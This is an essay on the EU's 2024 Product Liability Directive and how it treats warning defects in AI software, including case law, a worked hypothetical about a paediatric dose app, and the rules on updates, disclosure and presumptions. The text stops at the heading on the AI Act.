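# The EU Product Liability Directive of 2024 and Warning Defects in AI Software

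## Warnings and software under the 1985 directive

Product liability is the private law on who pays when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. In the European Union it is based on a directive, an EU law that each member state must transpose, meaning implement through its own legislation. The first product liability directive dates from 1985. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules cover products placed on the market earlier, so a court hearing a claim in 2028 over a program sold in 2025 may still have to decide whether the program was a product.

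### Liability without fault

In an ordinary negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the other side was careless, which is hard when any carelessness happened years ago in somebody else's design office. *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) of the Council of the European Communities made producers liable for damage caused by defects in their products, whether or not they had been careless. American lawyers call this strict liability. The Council's stated reason was that no-fault liability is "the sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern technological production.

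The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Damage means death, personal injury, or harm to property other than the product itself. Harm to property counts only if the property is for private use and the loss exceeds 500 ecus (the accounting unit that preceded the euro). Claimants have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Their rights lapse in any case ten years after the producer put that particular item into circulation, unless they have already sued.

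A producer can escape liability by proving one of a short list of defences. The later-defect defence requires proof that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation. The development risk defence requires proof that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states were free to leave this defence out of their statutes. Under Article 12, a clause limiting or excluding liability has no effect against the injured person, so terms of use that disclaim responsibility for errors do not affect a claim under the directive. A warning can affect the claim, however, because it bears on whether the product was defective.

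Lawyers usually sort defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a production error in one item or batch, such as a hairline crack in a bottle. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so it affects every item made to that plan. A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings, and even a well-designed and well-made product can have one if users aren't told what to avoid.

Article 6 of the 1985 directive applies one test to all three kinds of defect and uses none of these labels. A product is defective if it falls short of "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". A court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, the use people could reasonably be expected to make of it, and the time when it went into circulation. A product does not become defective merely because a better one comes out later. According to the preamble, the standard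 is what the public at large is entitled to expect, so neither the victim's hopes nor the maker's view of acceptable risk settles the question.

Under the 1985 directive, warnings matter mainly as part of a product's presentation, meaning how it is shown and explained to users. A clear warning can lower the level of safety that people are entitled to expect, or narrow the range of uses that the maker must anticipate. A faultlessly built product may be defective if it lacks a warning. If a user read the warning and went ahead anyway, Article 8 lets a court reduce or refuse compensation because of the user's own fault. The directive leaves it to the courts to decide how much danger a maker may leave in a product and cover with a warning.

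### Infected blood and misfiring airbags

In *A and Others v The National Blood Authority and Others* (2001), Mr Justice Burton heard claims by 114 people in the High Court of Justice in England. They had caught hepatitis C from blood and blood products, through transfusions from 1 March 1988 onwards. The opening of the judgment in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* records that they sued under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the British statute that transposed the 1985 directive. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but nobody had told patients. The case summary *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Another* notes that, with the knowledge of the time, it was not possible to tell which units were infected.

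Burton still found the blood defective. He refused to treat the unavoidability of the risk as a relevant circumstance under Article 6, according to the law firm CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*. The development risk defence also failed because the risk was known, even though no one could find it in an individual bag. The doctors' knowledge of the risk could not lower the expectations of a public that had not heard about it. The government decided not to appeal, and Lord Hunt told Parliament that ministers did not want to put the claimants through more uncertainty (Hansard, 2001).

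A warning leaflet might have helped the Blood Authority's defence, because a public that knows of a risk and accepts it may be entitled to expect less safety. But none of the patients in the case had been warned, and a warning is of limited use to someone who needs the transfusion anyway.

The German Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, examined the purpose of warnings in much more depth in a ruling of 16 June 2009. *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), a circular from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, contains the text. Two side airbags had gone off in a BMW 330d in April 2003. The driver said that this happened when the car went through a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge, that the airbags injured a carotid artery, and that a stroke followed. Two lower courts dismissed the claim. An expert had said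 that ultrasonic sensors around the car could prevent such misfires, but the appeal court thought them too elaborate and expensive to be required.

The federal judges ranked the maker's duties and put design first. A maker must take the safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible, provided they are ready for series production and reasonable in the circumstances. Following industry custom is no excuse, since a whole industry can lag behind. What is reasonable depends above all on the size of the danger, and then on production costs, sales prospects and the balance of costs and benefits. If no such measure can remove a danger, the maker must weigh the danger's gravity and likelihood against the product's benefits to decide whether the product may be sold at all.

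A manufacturer may rely on a warning only if it could not reasonably have designed the danger out. The warning must cover dangers from intended use and from obvious misuse, unless users already know of them. The judges reasoned that users must be able to decide for themselves whether the product's advantages are worth the risk, and to protect themselves as far as possible. Where health is at stake, a serious suspicion of harm is enough to trigger the duty to warn.

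BMW also argued that it had not known of the danger. A research report on 692 accidents with suspected airbag malfunctions had reached the company only in August 2000, after this car was on the road. The court accepted that the development risk defence can apply to warnings, but it asked whether the general risk, rather than this particular fault, was discoverable from the knowledge objectively available. The general risk was already known, as BMW's May 1999 recall of the previous model to install changed control software against this kind of misfire showed. BMW believed that a further revised system had solved the problem, but the judges held that this mistaken belief did not make a known danger unknowable. That reasoning could apply broadly to software patches.

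The appeal court had also doubted that a warning would have prevented the accident. The federal judges left the burden of proving causation with the claimant but added that a court may presume, unless the facts suggest otherwise, that people would have heeded a clear and plausible warning. They then sent the case back for new findings without deciding whether BMW was liable.

The two courts applied Article 6 differently. Burton excluded the question of whether anyone could have avoided the danger, while the German judges made it central to their account of design defects. Which approach is right matters a lot for a product with a known failure rate that nobody can reduce to zero.

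### A whole series at once

In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union, which gives binding interpretations of EU law to national courts, considered a related problem in *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13). Some of the company's pacemakers had a sealing component that could degrade and drain the battery early, as Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015) reported, and some of its implantable defibrillators had a different fault. The chance of failure was 17 to 20 times the normal one, according to the law firm Michelmores' *what constitutes defective product*. German health insurers wanted the company to pay for the replacement operations, but nobody had found a defect in these particular patients' devices.

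The Court held that where products of the same group or production series have a potential defect, a court may classify any one of them as defective without proof that it has the fault, according to the operative part of the ruling as given in In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety*. The cost of surgery was recoverable for the pacemakers. Crowell & Moring's *European Court Expands Product Liability Exposure for Medical Device Producers* explains that the recommended remedy for the defibrillators was a deactivation, and that the Court left the German judges to decide whether an operation had been necessary.

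Commentators dispute how far the ruling applies beyond heart patients. The passages quoted in the blog post *Don't skip a beat* rely on the particular vulnerability of people with such implants and the abnormal harm a failure could cause. The barrister West (2015), in *Defective Products*, reads the ruling as limited to such cases, and Michelmores calls it highly fact-specific. Bergkamp (2017), in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?*, criticised the test itself and discussed acceptable risk.

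Applying the ruling to software takes some inference, because copies of one version of a program are identical, whereas pacemakers from one series differ slightly, which is why the defect was only potential in each. If the flaw is in the code, every copy has it, and a claimant hardly needs *Boston Scientific* to establish that. The ruling would help more where a program goes dangerously wrong once in many thousand runs, on inputs that nobody can reproduce afterwards. A claimant could then argue that the raised failure rate is itself the defect. The claimant would still have to prove that the failure caused the harm, and a court following West's reading would look for stakes close to those of a pacemaker.

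### Horseradish, and whether software was a product

All of this applies only to products. The Court of Justice never ruled directly on whether software was a product under the 1985 directive, and its closest case concerned a newspaper.

On 31 December 2016, the Austrian *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a column by a member of a religious order, an expert in herbal medicine, who recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column gave the treatment time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. One reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, removed it after a toxic skin reaction, and sued the publisher. She asked for 4,400 euros and a declaration that the publisher was liable for any further harm, according to the Spanish text of the judgment (Tribunal de Justicia de la Unión Europea, *Sentencia de 10 de junio de 2021*, 2021).

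The Austrian Supreme Court told the EU Court of Justice that legal scholars disagreed about whether liability for a printed work covers its content. Some limited liability to defects in the physical object, such as a toxic book cover, because otherwise every written idea would be subject to no-fault liability. Others argued that people buy a printed work for its content, so they expect the content to be safe too.

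Advocate General Hogan, who advised the Court, sided with the first camp. He reasoned that a newspaper could injure someone through a protruding staple or toxic ink, but here the fault was in the intellectual content. The barrister Legh (2021) recounts in *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* that Hogan feared the opposite result would open the way to no-fault liability for lawyers' and accountants' advice and threaten press freedom.

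The Court agreed. It reasoned, as summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), that advice is a service and that the directive does not cover services. The bad advice did not make the newspaper defective either, because only a product's inherent characteristics count, including its presentation and use, and the advice had nothing to do with how to present or use a newspaper. The legislature had made no provision for harm from a service delivered through a product, and the judges considered the omission deliberate. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

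A blogger writing on Hogan's opinion, in *What's the worst that could happen?* (2021), had pointed out a difficulty. If wrong information never leads to no-fault liability, it is unclear how to treat faulty instructions, which are part of the defect test. The judgment at least partly answers this. The horseradish advice concerned the use of another item, whereas a drill's manual concerns the drill itself, so a mistake in the manual bears on the drill's presentation. This distinction works less well for a program whose whole job is to give advice, such as a dosage calculator, because a wrong answer looks like both bad advice about a medicine and a broken calculator.

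A claimant first had to show that software was a product under Article 2, which defined a product as "all movables" and added electricity. Software built into a machine caused little trouble in practice. In the airbag case the product was the car, and the judges did not consider whether its control software was a product too. A program on a disc at least had a physical carrier, but a download had none, and the definition left its status unclear. One could read the mention of electricity as proof that a product need not be tangible, or equally as the one exception that the legislature had spelled out.

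Mantrov (2023), in *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered by the Product Liability*, took the strict view that software is not a movable, so its developer is outside the directive altogether. Mantrov also argued that the maker of a home heating appliance is not liable under the directive if a faulty program in it sets the house on fire. This is hard to accept, because a heater that burns the house down lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, whichever part of it failed. The directive's wording supported the strict reading for downloads, but it was odd that the same program with the same bug might be a product on a disc and not when downloaded. Without the directive's no-fault liability, an injured user had to prove that someone at the software company had been careless.

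In its 2018 evaluation of the directive, available through EU Monitor, the European Commission concluded that the 1985 rules still worked for most goods but that basic terms, including "product", fitted digital technology badly. In November 2019 an expert group set up by the Commission recommended no-fault liability for defective digital content, whether or not it came in tangible form. The group also recommended liability for defects that appear after release, for as long as the producer controls the updates. *Krone* then made it unlikely that judges would interpret the 1985 text broadly enough to achieve the same result, given how much weight they had put on the legislature's silence. In 2022 the Commission proposed a new directive.

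## The 2024 text on software, instructions and warnings

The Commission published its proposal on 28 September 2022. According to Wagner's *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0* (2025), Parliament, Council and Commission had a deal by the end of 2023, whereas the 1985 directive took nine years from first draft to adoption. Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, is puzzled that industry did not visibly resist, even though it lost the 500-euro threshold for property damage and the option of a cap on total liability. One explanation he offers is that most consumer goods sold in Europe now come from outside Europe, so European trade associations had little reason to oppose the directive.

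The proposal became the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), dated 23 October 2024. The directive keeps the proposal's structure, but several wording changes affect what a maker can achieve with a warning.

### Software as a product, and the harm covered

Article 4(1) adds digital manufacturing files, raw materials and software to the 1985 definition of a product. Under recital 13, software counts as a product whether it is stored on a device, accessed over a network or run in the cloud as a subscription service, so it no longer matters whether it comes on a disc or as a download. Courts use recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, to interpret the articles, but recitals cannot override them. AI systems are among the recital's examples of software, and their providers count as manufacturers. The directive does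 not define software. According to the notes to the German government's bill to transpose the directive, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), this leaves room for future technology.

The directive also covers free products, as long as the maker supplies them in the course of a commercial activity. A chatbot company therefore cannot avoid liability merely because the injured person was using the free version.

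The main exception, in Article 2(2), is for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The articles of the Commission's proposal contained no such exception (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, 2022). Under recital 14, supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price, or if it takes personal data in exchange and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds a volunteer's free code into a product that it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in that code.

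Only natural persons can claim, and only for the damage listed in Article 6: death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for work is excluded.

Personal injury now expressly includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. Recital 21 narrows this to damage that a doctor has certified, that affects the person's general state of health and that could require therapy. A diagnosed depressive illness may therefore qualify, but distress after a disturbing conversation with a chatbot does not. A claimant who has suffered a listed kind of damage can also recover resulting financial losses, such as lost income, and compensation for pain and suffering where national law provides for it.

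Financial loss alone does not give rise to a claim, and neither do privacy infringements or discrimination. If a chatbot gives wrong tax advice and the user is fined, the directive offers no remedy, however poor the warnings were.

### How warnings enter the test for a defect

Article 7 of the 2024 directive, which replaces Article 6 of the 1985 directive, covers warnings, although the word "warning" does not appear in the 2024 directive's articles. Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that EU or national law requires.

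The proposal did not include the part about legal requirements. It helps a claimant when a safety law requires a particular warning and the maker has left it out, because the claimant does not have to argue about what people expect. But the drafting is inconsistent. Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an opinion for the German parliament's legal affairs committee, points out that a breach of safety law is a defect under Article 7 but only creates a presumption of one under the later rules on proof. Wagner expects the Court of Justice to resolve the conflict.

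The proposal measured safety by what "the public at large" is entitled to expect. The final article refers to "a person" instead, and "the public at large" now appears in recital 30. This probably changes little, since the 1985 directive also used "a person" in the article and "the public at large" in the preamble. Recital 30 also rules out the expectations of any particular person, so safety is not judged by what one user expects after studying every caveat, or by another user's blind trust in the program.

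Article 7(2) requires courts to consider all the circumstances and lists nine, four of which bear directly on warnings. Point (a) is the product's presentation and characteristics. The proposal mentioned only presentation, including the instructions for installation, use and maintenance. The final version adds labelling, design, technical features, composition and packaging. For an app, presentation presumably includes its name, its app store description, the way it displays its answers and any notice on the screen, so a court could compare the app's caveats with its advertising.

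Point (b) is reasonably foreseeable use. The proposal had "use and misuse", but the legislators removed misuse from the article and addressed it in recital 31, under which foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". The examples are a machine operator whose concentration lapses and the predictable behaviour of children. The final text may be slightly more favourable to makers than the proposal, which would have covered misuse that is easy to foresee but still unreasonable, such as spending an evening tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules.

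Even so, a maker cannot limit foreseeable use simply by declaring a purpose. Recital 46 covers the use described in the maker's information, the ordinary use that follows from the design, and any other use that could result from lawful and readily predictable behaviour. If many people ask a general chatbot about their symptoms, a "not for medical use" line in the terms does not make those questions unforeseeable.

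Clemens Danda, in a chapter of Ebers, Gsell and colleagues' *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* (2025), worries that makers may nevertheless use narrow statements of purpose to limit their liability more than liability law was meant to allow. This could happen because product safety law, to which the directive is now closely tied, often starts from the purpose that the maker has defined. Danda's example is the EU rules on electronic identification, under which providers are not liable if they have clearly told users the limits on use. Nothing in the 2024 directive gives AI makers a similar right, and Danda sees a tension between such rules and Article 7(2).

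Point (c) concerns a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Under recital 32, people may legitimately expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A notice that the system may behave unpredictably is therefore unlikely to protect the manufacturer, because the recital assigns that risk to it.

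Point (h) refers to the specific needs of the group of users for whom the product is intended, where the proposal referred to their specific "expectations". The change matters for warnings because a maker can lower users' expectations by telling them to expect less, without changing their needs. A text notice that is enough for an engineer may be worthless in an app for young children or people with dementia.

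### What a warning cannot do

The 1985 directive left courts to decide how far a warning can stand in for a safer product. Recital 31 of the 2024 directive partly answers that question. Courts should take a product's presentation into account, but warnings and other information are not enough "to make an otherwise defective product safe". A maker cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

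The word "otherwise" is hard to interpret. Presentation helps determine whether a product is defective, so it isn't obvious how a court can find the product defective before considering the warning. If the recital required courts to judge the product as if it had no warnings, a warning could never help the maker, and only a missing one could matter. This reading would make bleach and chainsaws defective, since both are acceptable only because users know how to handle them. It would also be hard to reconcile with the recital's opening sentence on presentation.

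The better reading, based on the words "sufficient" and "simply", is that a warning counts but is not enough on its own where the public is entitled to a safer product. The notes to the Bundesregierung's bill state only that added warnings do not rule out a defect, which is consistent with this reading. So is the German airbag judgment, which put design before warnings.

On this reading, the recital is strict for software makers. A saw maker has to pay for a guard on every saw, whereas a programmer can write a safety check once and copy it for nothing. If a software maker knows a danger well enough to describe it in a notice, it can often make the program refuse the dangerous task, or at least stop and ask a question. Wagner's account of the reform is consistent with this reading. He takes its guiding principle to be that liability follows control, and digital products shift control from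 the user to the maker, as when the driver of a self-driving car becomes a passenger. A warning gives the user the knowledge to avoid a danger, but it achieves little if the user has no means of avoiding it.

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are a harder case. They make errors that their developers cannot predict individually and that nobody has eliminated. Recital 31 does not settle whether a court should consider that such errors are unavoidable, as the German judges did with airbags, or disregard it, as Burton did with infected blood. If courts follow the German approach, an honest and specific warning about the remaining errors still serves a purpose.

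A product can also be defective solely because it lacks a warning. No article sets out the conditions for this, but they follow from the purpose of the defectiveness test. The product must carry a danger that the maker could not reasonably remove and that users would not recognise by themselves, and a warning must give users something useful to do about it. "This product can make mistakes" does little to meet the last condition, because it is true of every answer and doesn't help users pick out the dangerous ones. A product that carries this warning may therefore still have a warning defect. The claimant must also prove that the lack of a better warning caused the harm, subject to the presumptions in Article 10.

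### A wrong dose and the notice beneath it

Suppose a company puts an app on the EU market in 2027 that uses a language model to calculate medicine doses for children. A father enters his daughter's weight, the name of a syrup and the strength printed on the bottle, 24 milligrams per millilitre. The app correctly works out that she needs 60 milligrams, but then divides by 8, the strength of a weaker version of the syrup, instead of 24. The screen shows 7.5 millilitres, three times the correct dose of 2.5. The notice "can make mistakes, ask a doctor" appears below the figure in small grey letters. The father gives her the syrup, and she spends four days in hospital.

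The company's best argument is that the notice lowered the level of safety anyone could expect. A court must consider the notice as part of the app's presentation under Article 7, but it must also consider everything else about the app, including that it is a dose calculator and shows a precise figure in large type. Parents use such an app so that they can act on the figure, and it would be pointless if a doctor had to redo every calculation. A tired parent who doesn't ring a doctor at two in the morning is also a foreseeable user. The public can surely expect a calculator to use the number the user typed in, and under recital 31 the notice cannot cure its failure to do so.

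The result would differ if the arithmetic were right but the formula were unsafe for babies under six months and the app did not warn users. That omission could be a warning defect, and the general notice would not correct it. A court might still prefer to call it a design defect, because the app could have asked for the child's age and withheld the result for babies under six months.

The company may also use its notice as a disclaimer, perhaps by repeating the words about mistakes in its terms of use and adding that it accepts no liability for wrong doses. Under Article 15, a contract term cannot limit or exclude liability towards the injured person, and neither can national law, for example by setting a financial ceiling. The clause therefore has no effect on the girl's claim, even if her father ticked a box to accept it. The words about mistakes can still be relevant as information about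 the product.

Finally, the company may say that the father should have heeded the notice. Under Article 13(2), a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the damage was caused both by the defect and by the fault of the victim or someone for whom the victim is responsible. If an adult had taken the overdose, the company could argue that ignoring the notice was careless. That argument would not be strong, because a notice that appears under every answer gives no particular reason to distrust this one. It would be stronger if the software had shown a red alert saying that the dose exceeded the maximum for the patient's weight.

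However, the injured person here is the girl, and a small child is not responsible for her father. He appears to be a third party under the wording of Article 13, and under Article 13(1) a third party's contribution does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. The company could at most try to recover part of the money from him, if national law allows it. A notice addressed to parents may therefore do nothing to reduce a child's claim.

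### Whether a chatbot's answer is only information

All this assumes that the directive covers the wrong dose. Recital 13 confirms that software is a product but states that information is not, so product liability does not cover the content of e-books or media files, or mere source code. The words "7.5 millilitres" on a screen look very much like information, and in *Krone* the wrong treatment time for horseradish did not make the newspaper a defective product.

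Wagner concludes that product liability does not apply when a chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice, even if someone's health suffers as a result. He concedes that the reasoning in *Krone* is now weaker, because the Court relied on the distinction between products and services and the new directive covers some digital services. But he thinks recital 13 preserves the outcome, which he supports. In his view, the concept of a defect gives a court no proper way to weigh freedom of information against other fundamental rights. The injured user would have to rely on other grounds in national law, such as negligence. The company's notice would then be irrelevant under the directive, because there would be no liability to reduce.

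In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, Schmidt-Kessel (2026) agrees that data and information as such are still not products, but says that they can be components of one and that a supplier of faulty data may be liable as a component manufacturer. If the dose app had taken the wrong strength from a table that another firm supplied, the family could argue that the table was a defective component of a defective app. Schmidt-Kessel also regards it as self-evident that the new law covers all software that causes or helps to cause bodily injury.

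Danda gives the fullest reply to Wagner's position, arguing that the exclusion is aimed at content that people make directly for other people to read, watch or hear. Danda considers it peculiar that a strict application of *Krone* to software would separate harmful output from the defective program that produced it. Including AI systems in the directive would mean little if their output did not count. Danda also points to digital manufacturing files, which are products because they contain "functional information" that controls a machine. Language models blur this category, since the same model may generate both a robot's movement plans and its speech to the people around it.

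Danda does not want to abolish the exclusion altogether, but would ask whether the output has a purely technical use, whether a machine generated it without human contribution, and whether a person has real influence over what happens with it. The last question is harder to answer for the dose app than it seems, because the father read the figure and decided to act on it. Danda would answer that people who come to rely on such systems stop checking them, and so have little real control.

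For the dose app, Danda's side has the stronger argument. The recital's examples are finished files, but it also describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which is what happened here. The family can treat the app as the product without claiming that the figure is one, because the figure is only how the app's malfunction reached the child. Under Wagner's view, the company would oddly be liable if the app sent the same wrong figure straight to an infusion pump, but not if it displayed it to a parent. Freedom of information also has little bearing on a division error.

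The objection is stronger for general chatbots, which explain, summarise and argue as well as calculate. The sentence on information in recital 13 makes no exception for machine-written text, and the notes to the German government's bill only repeat the recital's examples, so the Court of Justice will probably have to settle the question. A chatbot that repeated the horseradish column, including the misprint, would be a much harder case than the dose app, because a person made the mistake and the software only reproduced it.

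## Updates, evidence and national laws as the directive takes effect

The 1985 directive judged a product by the safety people could expect on the day it went into circulation. That suited bottle makers, who cannot change bottles they have already sold. The company behind the dose app, however, can correct its division error for every user at once. The 2024 directive also considers how long the maker could still do something about a danger.

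### How long a maker stays in control

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control over a product if it supplies or changes part of the product, or agrees to let someone else do so. It also has control if it can supply software updates, directly or through a third party, even if it has never sent one.

A court normally assesses a product's safety as of the day it came onto the market, but under Article 7(2)(e) it uses the day the product left the maker's control, if that was later. An online chatbot stays under its maker's control for as long as the service runs. In that case, according to the notes to the German government's bill, the court should use the moment of the harm. If the dose app comes out in 2027 and injures a child in 2029, the company has to meet the safety expectations of 2029.

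The 2024 directive keeps the later-defect defence in Article 11(1)(c), but the maker's control also removes most of it, and nearly all of it for AI companies. Article 11(2) rules out the defence when the cause of the defect was within the maker's control and was software, an update, a connected digital service, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety.

A company can still use the defence when it did not control the cause of the defect. Suppose a user connects the dose app to another developer's plug-in, which confuses milligrams with micrograms. Under recital 18, a company does not consent to an add-on merely by making the connection technically possible, so it could still use the defence. The Bundesrat, the chamber of Germany's state governments, objected that the bill's wording seemed to remove the defence whenever the company still controlled the product,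 even if it did not control the cause. The federal government replied that the bill's reference to the definition of control was enough, but the Bundesrat's wording is closer to the directive.

The directive is less clear about when a manufacturer's control ends. Software companies usually announce an end of support, but the directive defines control by the ability to supply updates, and a company can still write a patch after announcing that it won't. Read literally, the definition could extend control until the company closes. The firmest limit is Article 17, which keeps the ten-year cut-off for claims but extends it to 25 years if the victim could not sue in time because the injury was slow to emerge.

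### Whether makers must add warnings later

Recital 51 states that the directive imposes no obligation to provide updates, so an uninjured user cannot use the directive to demand a patch. Article 7(3) extends to updates the 1985 directive's rule that a product is not defective merely because a better one is later released. Without this protection, companies might hold back improvements for fear that releasing them would be used as evidence against earlier versions. The protection is narrow, however, because the bug report that led to a patch might still prove a defect.

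In practice, this is still close to a duty. Suppose the company learns a year after release that its formula is unsafe for babies under six months, and does nothing. If the app then injures a baby, the court will ask what safety people could expect on that day, and the company cannot defend itself by saying that the danger was unknown at release. The German notes call this an *Obliegenheit*, something nobody can force a person to do but which the person neglects to their own disadvantage. They apply the term to adapting a product to new safety requirements, following scientific progress, and fixing defects that become discoverable later.

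The notes refer to fixing defects rather than warning about them. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a late warning mainly helps with dangers the company cannot fix, or cannot fix yet. If a safe calculation formula for babies takes three weeks to test, the company should warn parents on the first day and, better still, block the calculation for that age group.

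For an object without software, the maker's control usually ends at the sale, so this reasoning does not apply, but national law based on fault can still make the maker liable. In Germany, general tort law requires makers to monitor their products after sale and warn of dangers that emerge, and the bill leaves such fault-based claims in place. This duty is sometimes easier to satisfy than the directive. In a 2008 case about unsafe nursing beds, the German Federal Court of Justice held that the maker did not have to pay for refitting them. A company that monitors its product carefully but misses a danger is not at fault and so not liable under this duty, whereas careful monitoring is no defence under the directive. But German tort law also covers some harm that the directive leaves out, such as damage to equipment used only for work.

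### Unknowable defects and chatbots released earlier

The development risk defence also changes when the manufacturer keeps control of the product. Under Article 11(1)(e), the manufacturer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect from the objective state of knowledge at release "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, and the German notes use the end of that period, which suggests that the word "or" does not let the manufacturer choose the more convenient date. On this reading, if a university team publishes a paper in 2028 on how to detect a fault, a manufacturer that still controls the software cannot call the fault undiscoverable in 2029. The recital bases the test on the most advanced accessible knowledge, so it does not matter whether anyone at the company had read the paper.

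The defence will rarely help with the ordinary errors of language models, because the general risk of such errors is well known, and knowledge of the general risk was enough to defeat the defence in the German airbag case. A company would need to show that the kind of failure was new to science.

Article 18 lets member states keep existing rules that deny this defence. They may also introduce new rules of this kind for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it and they first notify the Commission. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence entirely. A Finnish user could therefore recover damages for harm from a danger that no warning could have mentioned because nobody knew of it.

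These rules apply only to products released under the new law, and many chatbots came out earlier. Ordinary updates do not change which law applies, but a substantial modification does, because under recital 40 the modified product counts as placed on the market when the change is made, whether through an update or the system's continuous learning. Under Article 4(18), courts first look to product safety law for the threshold. If it has none, the change must meet two conditions. It must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or raise the level of risk.

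A general chatbot released in 2025 stays under the old law after a 2027 patch that stops it crashing. If the company adds a tool for calculating children's medicine doses, the purpose changes and a new hazard appears, so the new law should apply. Replacing the underlying model with a much stronger one is harder to classify, because the company may say that it always planned to change models and wrote this into its risk assessment. This gives companies an incentive to write vague assessments that cover every possible change. A claimant might avoid the problem by arguing that a model with its own name and launch is a new product.

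Article 8(2) treats another firm as the manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product without the original maker's consent, for example by retraining a model for medical use, and then offers the result on the market. The firm can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. That may be difficult with a neural network, since retraining can alter the model's behaviour in areas the firm did not intend to change.

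### Getting evidence from the company

An injured person usually has a screenshot and a medical report, while the company has the logs, test results and internal messages. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. According to the German notes, the claimant must already have filed suit, and can normally meet this threshold by setting out a coherent claim with concrete indications that it is probably sound.

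The girl's family could meet this standard with the screenshot, the syrup bottle and the hospital records. They could then ask for the record of the session, the model version, earlier reports of wrong doses and any tests of whether parents see the small grey notice. Under recital 42, the company may have to compile scattered data into a new document, and the court can require it to present the evidence in an understandable form. The company can also ask for evidence, such as the father's messages from that night, if it shows that it needs them for its defence.

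Companies worry about how far such requests may go. Reed Smith warns its clients that disclosure could reach messages from their in-house lawyers, which are not privileged in many member states. The Bundesrat feared that claimants would make overly broad requests because they would lose nothing by asking. It wanted the German statute to forbid fishing for irrelevant facts and to require claimants to describe the evidence as precisely as they reasonably can.

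The federal government replied that German courts already have similar powers, and that limiting requests to what is necessary and proportionate prevents blanket ones. To protect trade secrets, a German judge can restrict access to documents and hearings, but must admit at least one person from each side and its lawyers. The government also said that the rules cover only existing evidence and create no new duties to keep records. This is only partly reassuring, because the government accepts in its own notes that a defendant may have to create new documents from existing data.

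The government's estimate of disclosure costs is hard to believe for AI cases. It expected about 1,000 disclosure requests a year and assumed each would take a company 40 minutes, which comes to 26,000 euros a year for the whole economy. Finding and explaining the relevant logs of a single chatbot could easily take longer than 40 minutes.

### What a court can presume

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, as the 1985 directive did, but adds several rebuttable presumptions. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. If the dose company withholds its session records from the family, it has to prove that the app wasn't defective.

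A court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The example in recital 46 is an exploding glass bottle. An app that divides by 8 after the user has typed 24 seems comparable, since anyone can redo the calculation. The rule is meant to spare claimants from proving what nobody could seriously dispute in court. A wrong division meets that test even though the tired father missed it, so the company would have a weak argument if it objected that the malfunction can't have been obvious to him.

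Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. This presumption clearly applies when a triple dose is followed by symptoms of overdose. It could matter even more for warning defects. If the app lacked a warning about babies under six months and harmed a four-month-old in the way the warning should have described, the company would arguably have to prove that the parents would have ignored the warning.

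Article 10(4) requires a court to presume the defect, the causal link or both if, despite disclosure of evidence, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them but shows that they are likely. These difficulties can come from technical or scientific complexity, and recital 48 gives machine learning as an example. The claimant must argue that the difficulties exist but does not have to prove them or explain how the AI system works.

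A claimant who complains only that a visible notice was too small or too vague will struggle to show excessive difficulties. The judge can read the notice and needs no expertise in machine learning to assess it. Whether a parent would have obeyed a clearer notice is a question about human behaviour, which courts routinely decide.

That changes when the adequacy of the notice depends on how the system behaves. "Can make mistakes" might be a fair warning if the system gets one dose in ten million wrong, but it is badly misleading if the rate is one in two hundred. If the logs are incomplete and the model has changed since, the family may be unable to establish the error rate even after disclosure. A user who develops depression over months of conversations may likewise be unable to show that the chatbot contributed to it. The fact that the notice itself is easy to examine should not defeat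 the presumption in such cases if the difficulty lies in proving something else.

### Breaches of the AI Act

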